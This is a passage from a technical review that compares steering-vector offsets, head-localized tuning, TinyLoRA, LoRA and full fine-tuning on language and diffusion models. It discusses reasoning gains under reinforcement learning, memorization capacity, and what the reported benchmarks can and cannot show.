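To see what the offsets do, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2025) trained one layer's vector at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the untuned models with both greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and sampling, which draws the next token at random according to its probability. They ran the trained models with sampling.

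| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untuned, greedy | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Switching the untuned Llama model from sampling to greedy decoding raises its score by 9.8 points, which is 70% of the gain from training an offset in every layer. On Qwen, the same switch achieves 37% of the gain from training. Much of the training gain on Llama may therefore come from making the model more likely to choose the tokens it already ranks highest. The earlier study measured gains from the greedy score, so the shares it reports exclude this effect.

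Training a single vector, which has only 3,584 parameters on Qwen, achieves most of the gain from full fine-tuning, but the result depends on the vector's layer. On Qwen, vectors in layers 23 and 24 scored about 21, while those in layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5 and 38.2. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* traces the low scores in layers 23 and 24 to the normalization step at the start of layer 25.

The vector in the last layer has no later layers to act on, so it can only make some words more likely and others less likely. On Qwen it mainly promotes "To" as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the untuned model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. On Llama the vector favours "Step". Adding that word to the prompt also helped, and with greedy decoding it helped more than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps acting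 on the output after the first word.

Vectors in earlier layers have different effects. The one in Qwen's second-to-last layer raises the probability of words such as "calculations" and of symbols that begin a line of code. It works mostly through the last layer's feed-forward block and leaves the attention patterns nearly unchanged.

The offsets also partly work in related models. Offsets trained in all layers of the Llama base model gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own offsets. Offsets trained in the instruction-tuned version gave the base model 28% of the gain it got from its own. Moving offsets from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the latter worse.

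### From a whole layer to a few heads

Head offsets are a restricted form of layer offset. The success of layer offsets therefore shows that a constant edit can be enough for this kind of training, but it doesn't show that editing only a few heads would be enough.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports a test that resembles an experiment on attention heads. The test used a vector trained just after the attention block in the last layer, where head offsets would enter. On Qwen, this scored 38.8, about three-quarters of the way from the untuned model's greedy score to the full fine-tuning score. Offsets on all 28 heads in that layer could produce the same vector if the output matrix is invertible. Those heads are 3.6% of the model's total, close to LoFiT's smaller budget.

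So a small head budget can in principle express an edit that produces much of the improvement, at least on this model. But the edit uses every head in one layer. Spreading the same budget across the model would allow only one head per layer, each limited to 128 of the 3,584 dimensions. On Llama, a vector in the same place scored 19.9, below the untuned model's greedy score, so any useful head offsets in that model would have to be in earlier layers.

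Another result suggests that excluding directions can hurt performance. At each of layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, the researchers trained a new vector constrained to be orthogonal to the one they had already found. Neither new vector performed as well as the original, although each could still vary in 3,583 dimensions. Fine-tuning only heads that can't write along the useful direction might do no better.

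They also looked for individual heads responsible for the effect by adding the trained vector from the second-to-last layer to the input of one part of the last attention block at a time. On Qwen, adding it only to the input of one value head recovered the part of the gain that was lost when the vector skipped the attention block. This edit is effectively a head offset, but in Qwen2.5 models of this size seven query heads share each value head, so it changes the outputs of seven heads. On Llama, no single head recovered all of the lost gain.

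This experiment inserted an already trained vector into heads, and none of the offset studies here used reinforcement learning to train offsets on selected heads. In the closest experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the weights of half the heads and found that random halves sometimes did as well as top-ranked ones. A direct test would compare one offset per layer with offsets trained on 3% of the heads, chosen by LoFiT's scalings, at random, or all from one layer.

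### Reasoning training with 13 parameters

One vector per layer is far from the smallest edit that works. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a method they call TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, which finds the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices share. Because of this sharing, 13 numbers are enough to adjust all 196 weight matrices in the model, seven in each of 28 layers.

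Morris and colleagues first trained on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and to 95% with 120. They then trained on harder problems and tested on six benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not given |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
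| 6,272 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| all | 55.2 | 59.5 |

On the instruction-tuned model, training 13 parameters gives 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gives 87%. On the mathematics model, training 100,352 parameters, as many as one offset per layer uses, gives only 80%. Sinii and colleagues measured 99% on this model, but Morris and colleagues took their scores for the untuned and fully fine-tuned models from another paper. They also picked the best of seven learning rates for each size of edit, which may slightly inflate the results for small edits.

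The rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K probably overstates what the model learned. In the second experiment, the published score for the same untuned model is 88.2%, and training 13 parameters raises it to 91.8%. The two experiments end at nearly the same accuracy but start 12 points apart, so most of the first gain may come from the prompt or the answer format.

Qwen needed fewer parameters than Llama to reach every level of accuracy. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case a tiny edit would only have to bring out something the model already does well.

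Supervised training gained much less from tiny edits. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a supervised model has to learn every word of the solution, including phrasing that doesn't affect the answer. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and the irrelevant differences cancel out over many attempts.

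This is plausible, but the supervised model learned from solutions it hadn't written. An instruction-tuned model may already solve school problems in a better way than the training data shows, and copying another style could hurt its performance at any size. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would distinguish between the two explanations.

This result contrasts with that of Sehanobish and Lovering, who found that training up to 100,000 random entries of a LoRA matrix did almost nothing under reinforcement learning. TinyLoRA also uses random numbers, but it uses them to combine the strongest directions of each matrix. The directions an edit can reach may matter more than how many numbers it trains. TinyLoRA changes every layer at once, so its success does not support tuning only a few heads.

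### A LoRA of equal size, on image and video models

In the mathematics experiments, the LoRA had far more parameters than the layer offsets. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two methods with equal numbers of parameters, on image and video generators. These were diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into a picture over several dozen steps. The researchers took models that others had already tuned and fitted offsets to the untuned versions to match the tuned models' output at each step as closely as possible. They then fitted a LoRA of the same size to the same samples. On the image model SD3.5-M, the offsets and the new LoRA each had 288,768 parameters, while the LoRA they imitated had 18.8 million.

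The table shows how much of the tuned model's improvement each edit recovered.

| Tuned model | Original training | Offsets | LoRA of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, human preference | reinforcement | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, legible text | reinforcement | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| SD3.5-M, several objects | reinforcement | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev, preference (PickScore) | reinforcement | 92.1% | 89.5% |
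| FLUX.1-dev, preference (HPSv2.1) | reinforcement | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Wan2.1, video | reinforcement | 111.9% | 69.7% |
| Wan2.2, video | reinforcement | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev, six invented people | supervised | 68–83% | 81–91% |
| Four public subjects | supervised | 73–95% | 94–100% |

After reinforcement learning, LoRA had no detectable advantage over the offsets on any model, and the offsets did much better on Wan2.1. Supervised training used DreamBooth, which teaches a model to draw a new person or object from a few pictures. There, LoRA recovered more than the offsets for each of the six invented people. The offsets captured the general appearance but lost details, such as the painted face of a toy cat.

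Offsets can also learn directly from the reward. When Meral and colleagues trained only the offsets on SD3.5-M by reinforcement learning, they reached 104% of the tuned model's gain on human preference and 105% on legible text. (A version of the preference model trained without a penalty for drifting from the original gained more than either.)

The equal-sized LoRA changed only the attention output matrices, so a different LoRA of that size might have done better. In a similar fit, a rank-32 LoRA with 65 times as many parameters as the offsets recovered about 98% of the preference gain, compared with 91% for the offsets. So an input-dependent edit can still add a little after reinforcement learning if it is large enough.

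### How far the image results carry over to language

In both the image and language experiments, constant vectors recover most of what reinforcement learning achieves, whether they imitate a tuned model or learn from the reward. The finding that LoRA adds nothing at equal parameter count comes only from images so far. In the closest language comparison, on GSM8K and MATH, LoRA was usually ahead after reinforcement learning, but it also had far more parameters. A rank-1 LoRA on one square matrix per layer would be a much fairer test, because it would have only twice as many parameters as the offsets.

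Differences are also to be expected because Meral and colleagues used separate vectors for text and image tokens, for early and late steps, and for the passes with and without the prompt, while a language offset is the same everywhere in its layer. This probably isn't decisive, because on SD3.5-M a simpler set with separate vectors only for text and image tokens still achieved most of the preference gain.

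How the offsets act within the model seems to differ more. On SD3.5-M, they act mainly through what image tokens read from text tokens. Restoring the original text keys and values for image tokens to read left only 10% to 21% of the gain. Shifting only the text keys changes the split of attention between text and image by an amount that depends on the prompt. In a language model, where every token gets the same vector, the shift in the keys cancels out apart from normalization and position encoding. The offset then has to act through the queries, the values and the feed-forward blocks, and on Qwen the feed-forward block accounted for most of the effect.

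The contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning is even harder to generalize, because the tasks differed as well as the training method. The DreamBooth models learned subjects that the untuned model couldn't draw, while reinforcement learning mostly improved things the model could already do some of the time. LoRA's advantage may therefore come from the new content rather than from supervised training itself. On language tasks, LoFiT and LoRA performed nearly equally after supervised training on a few hundred examples, and most of those tasks needed little new knowledge.

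## Larger training sets and new knowledge

The papers that introduced LoFiT, JoLA and AHR train on at most about 1,000 examples per task, and none of them reports a score for full fine-tuning. Someone with 100,000 examples, or with facts the model has never seen, has to work out indirectly how these methods would do. LoRA can serve as a bridge, because the head-tuning papers compare their methods with LoRA, and other researchers compare LoRA with full fine-tuning:

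full − LoFiT = (full − LoRA) + (LoRA − LoFiT)

Adding the gap between head methods and LoRA to the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning gives the exact gap between head methods and full fine-tuning only if all three scores come from the same experiment. In practice, the first gap was measured on a few hundred short-answer examples, with a rank-8 LoRA on two matrices per layer. The best measurements of the second gap come from other tasks, with far more data and much larger LoRAs. The estimate also fails if head methods run out of capacity as the data grows. AHR's lead over LoRA, for example, is gone by 100 examples.

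### Where LoRA trails full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2-7B on code and on mathematics. One set of runs used question-and-answer pairs, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. The other used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. LoRA changed every weight matrix. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval after training on code, and on GSM8K after training on mathematics.

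| Training data | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, question-and-answer pairs | 41.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, question-and-answer pairs | 62.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Code, raw text | lower | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, raw text | lower | 20.3 | 29.3 |

When trained on raw text, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning at every rank. After 20 billion tokens of code, it did about as well as full fine-tuning after 4 billion. When trained on question-and-answer pairs, LoRA caught up at rank 256, but at rank 16, a common choice, it scored only 35.8 on code. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning have a rank 10 to 100 times higher than those from a typical LoRA, which may explain part of the gap.

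A rank-256 LoRA on every matrix of this model has about 640 million parameters, nearly a tenth of the model and 150 times as many as the LoRA in the LoFiT study. LoFiT's tie with that small LoRA is therefore not evidence that it would tie with one large enough to match full fine-tuning on code.

Full fine-tuning also reduced performance on other tasks more than LoRA did, at least after training on code. Biderman and colleagues averaged scores on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on the code question-and-answer pairs, the average was 41.4 with full fine-tuning and 50.9 with a rank-64 LoRA. The rank-64 LoRA had learned less code than full fine-tuning, but the rank-256 LoRA had learned as much and still forgot less.

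On mathematics, the difference nearly disappeared, with averages of 55.9 for full fine-tuning and 56.7 for LoRA at rank 256. Full fine-tuning gave a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting, so LoRA doesn't always cause less forgetting for the same amount of learning.

Thinking Machines reached a more favourable view of LoRA a year later. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instructions and reasoning examples at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. High-rank LoRAs followed the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRAs followed it at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. Thinking Machines conclude that learning slows down when a LoRA runs out of capacity.

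Capacity doesn't explain all of Biderman and colleagues' results, though. By Thinking Machines' rough figures of 1 bit of information per token of text and 2 bits of storage per parameter, the code pairs contain about 73 million bits, and a rank-64 LoRA could store about 320 million. It still trailed full fine-tuning by 8 points, and higher ranks already scored better than lower ones after the first pass through the data. The difference from Thinking Machines' results may arise because Thinking Machines measured loss, while Biderman and colleagues tested whether generated programs ran correctly. Learning rates that suited some ranks better than others could also have contributed.

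On Llama 3.1 8B, a LoRA with 250 million parameters in the attention matrices did clearly worse than one with 240 million in the feed-forward blocks. Adding attention matrices to the feed-forward LoRA brought no further gain. Head-localized methods change only the attention blocks, so they may fall behind as datasets grow. This is only a hint, because they train offsets rather than LoRA matrices.

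With reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, however, even a rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning, which fits the finding that one trained offset per layer is often enough.

### A controlled comparison on prompt safety

Some reported gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning come from how researchers set up the comparison. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) kept the conditions as equal as possible. They trained models with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples. They applied LoRA at rank 16 to every linear layer, which added 8.1 million parameters. Most scores are averages of 15 runs.

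They used two matching models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole text at once, while the decoder reads from left to right like the other language models discussed here. The table shows the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

| Model | What the model produces | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | label from an added classifier | preset | 82.6 | 84.6 |
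| Encoder | label from an added classifier | tuned | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Decoder | label from an added classifier | preset | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder | written label | preset | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Decoder | written label, then a reason | preset | 82.7 | 82.6 |

At the preset learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points whenever the models learned from labels alone. On the encoder, the lead disappeared when both methods used the same learning-rate search.

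The preset learning rates followed the common rule that LoRA needs a rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and the best rates in the search had the same ratio. But both preset rates were four times too high. In the search, using them instead of the best rates lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for LoRA but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning.

The format of the answer made little difference by itself. LoRA's gap was the same with a written label as with a label from an added classifier, although Alderete and colleagues had expected the written label to be harder for LoRA. Training the decoder to add a one-sentence reason after the label raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and closed the gap. Because the label comes first, the reason can't influence it at test time and must help through training.

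They then tested why the reasons helped by replacing them with other text. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the original gain, so some of the benefit depended on the content of the reason written for each prompt.

Part of the gain might reflect a badly tuned baseline, because the search did not cover the decoder's learning rates. Halving LoRA's rate, with no reasons added, raised the score for written labels by 1.7 points. Even so, the result is a reason for caution in linking LoFiT's results to full fine-tuning, because most of LoFiT's tasks have short answers and a gap measured on those may not carry over to longer ones.

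Alderete and colleagues also describe an older problem with reports that small edits match full fine-tuning. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, a 2022 paper, many earlier studies chose the best checkpoint (a saved stage of training) on the same data they used to report the score. This rewards lucky fluctuations, so it tends to help the method with noisier results. With separate data for choosing checkpoints and 10 to 20 runs per method, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Yin and colleagues used separate validation data for LoFiT, but two runs per score were too few to detect a gap of that size.

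### How much 12,288 numbers can hold

LoFiT's offsets on 96 heads of Llama 2-7B contain 12,288 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can hold at most 196,608 bits. In practice, gradient-based training stores far less.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information a LoRA adapter can store. They trained models to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are random, any improvement in prediction must come from memory. If a sequence can be encoded in 300 bits using a trained model's probabilities, the model has stored the other 404. Tan and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped growing.

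They trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, which stored 3.95 bits per parameter. They then trained several smaller edits to the same model, including a LoRA with exactly 12,288 parameters. The last column applies each measured rate to an edit of that size.

| What training changes | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Bits in 12,288 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, feed-forward blocks | 38,400 | 3.06 | 37,600 |
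| LoRA, all matrices, rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,400 |
| LoRA, attention matrices | 36,864 | 2.03 | 24,900 |
| Vectors placed before the text | 36,480 | 0.19 | 2,300 |

This study did not measure head offsets. They may store less than LoRA, because they add the same vector whatever the text. In the original ReFT paper's memorization test, which used a single fixed prompt, the edit also amounted to adding one fixed vector. It recovered at most 128 random tokens with 4,097 trained numbers. LLaMA has 32,000 possible tokens, so this is at most 0.47 bits per number. At that rate, LoFiT's offsets would hold about 5,800 bits.

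The next table compares the more generous figure of 29,400 bits with three training sets. A choice among four options counts as 2 bits, and a token of ordinary text counts as about 1 bit, following Thinking Machines.

| Training set | Information | Compared with 29,400 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions with four options | 600 bits | 2% |
| 1,000 worked solutions of 200 tokens | 200,000 bits | 7 times |
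| Biderman and colleagues' code pairs | 73 million bits | 2,500 times |

The offsets could memorize every answer in a small multiple-choice set, so they could overfit it despite having few parameters. They can store at most 196,608 bits, and the set of code pairs is about 370 times larger than that, so they couldn't memorize it.

The estimate depends on three main assumptions:

- **Storage rate.** It assumes that offsets on a 7-billion-parameter model store as much per number as a tiny LoRA on a model 3,000 times smaller. The rate can vary a lot between models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention LoRAs stored only 0.53 bits per parameter, compared with 2.27 for feed-forward LoRAs of similar size.
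- **Training length.** Tan and colleagues trained for 256,000 steps. At 16,000 steps, the rank-1 LoRA had stored 1.70 bits per parameter instead of 2.39, and LoFiT's runs last a few hundred steps at most.
- **Need for storage.** It treats everything in the training set as something the model has to store, which greatly overstates what most tasks require.

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how large the overstatement can be. They trained a LoRA with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. Accuracy on new sums rose from 77% to about 95%, but the LoRA stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained for mathematical reasoning take up 208 bits. The capacity estimate limits how much a head edit can memorize, but a model can improve at a task while memorizing very little.

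### Bringing out an ability and teaching a new one

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the useful part of what a model learns. Go through the training examples once and count how many bits the model needs to predict each answer just before it trains on that example. Then subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

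excess description length = Σ (bits for each training answer) − n × (final bits per new answer)

Suppose a model starts by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per answer. If ten examples bring the loss down to 0.1 bits, the excess is about 9 bits, and if it takes 500 examples, the excess is about 450 bits. With random labels, the excess is close to zero, because memorizing them doesn't help the model answer new questions. The excess therefore measures something quite different from Tan and colleagues' stored bits.

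Bringing out an ability the model already has should take little of this information, while teaching it a new one should take much more. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to arithmetic, reading, science questions and other tasks, reports a difference of orders of magnitude. In some cases, a single example was enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. The measure also predicted when LoRA would fall behind full fine-tuning.

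*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between an untuned and a fully fine-tuned model, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. LoFiT's 12,288 parameters fall in that second range, so it could have achieved its good results on reasoning tasks even if attention heads are not an especially good place to train.

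The model also affects whether a training set brings out an existing ability or has to teach a new one. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 long worked solutions were enough to recover much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but they helped the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions little or made them worse. Morris and colleagues found a similar trend when training very few parameters. Training 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 16 parameters of the 3-billion-parameter version gave only 29%. A head budget too small for a 7-billion-parameter model might therefore be enough for a larger one.

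Learning a simple answer format usually takes little information too. Donoway and colleagues treat it as a brief early phase of training, separate from learning the task. A model's score may therefore jump after a few examples only because the model has learned the format, as probably happened with several of the untuned models in the JoLA study.

New facts are much more demanding, because the model has to store each one separately. Tan and colleagues added made-up codes to a training set, with answers that the model couldn't work out from the question. After supervised training, a LoRA had stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. An eight-digit code carries about 26 bits, and the LoRA had stored 4.5 of them if the code appeared once in the training set, compared with 23.8 if it appeared 16 times. The LoRA had enough capacity to store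 every code, so its size didn't cause the shortfall.

Reinforcement learning taught the model none of the codes, because the model almost never guessed one correctly and so training had nothing to reward. The success of layer offsets in reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that they can teach facts. Sinii and colleagues themselves assume that a fixed vector can only strengthen features the model already has.

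At the storage rates above, 12,288 numbers would hold between about 90 and 1,100 eight-digit codes. Head offsets might not reach the upper figure, because an offset adds the same vector for every name and has to rely on later layers to turn it into different answers, whereas a LoRA can respond to each name directly.

### Direct tests on large datasets, new facts and long answers

The most useful direct test on larger datasets is JoLA's extended learning curve, where LoRA had overtaken JoLA by the time the training set reached 20,000 examples. The tasks were SIQA and WinoGrande, where each answer carries 1 to 1.6 bits, so 20,000 answers carry 20,000 to 32,000 bits. JoLA's final edits contain about 16,000 numbers, which would hold roughly 38,000 bits if each number stored as much as one in the rank-1 LoRA. LoRA moves ahead at about the dataset size where JoLA's edits would start to reach capacity.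 This may be a coincidence, because the model can already answer many of the questions and JoLA may keep more edits when it has more data.

The other large runs are weaker evidence. *You Only Pass Once* trained LoFiT on up to 15,000 items but had no LoRA baseline. LoReFT did better relative to LoRA when trained on 170,000 commonsense questions than on 10,000 arithmetic problems, but the type of task seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. LoReFT's edits also vary with the input, so these results don't show what a constant offset can do.

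None of the head-offset studies discussed here tests whether a model can learn new facts and recall them later. MQuAKE is a knowledge-editing benchmark, but its prompts state the changed fact, so the model only has to reason from it. LoFiT's shortfall on some commonsense and mathematics tasks does not show whether a model can do this either, because those tasks mostly draw on what the model learned in pretraining. Training head offsets on made-up codes, like those Tan and colleagues planted, would test this with little compute.

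Results on long answers depend on whether the model can already write them. Layer offsets matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems with long solutions, but the training rewarded solutions the model had written itself. Morris and colleagues found in their supervised runs that copying long solutions from elsewhere takes far more parameters.

Reproducing a long text word for word is harder still. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LoRA Remembers?* that a model that always picks the most likely next token will repeat a text exactly if it gives each correct token a probability above one half. A single token below that level can cause errors in the rest of the text. They found that how much a LoRA memorizes follows a power law in its number of parameters and the length of the text. Nobody seems to have measured this relationship for head offsets, and the longest texts in JoLA's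 tests were short summaries of news articles.
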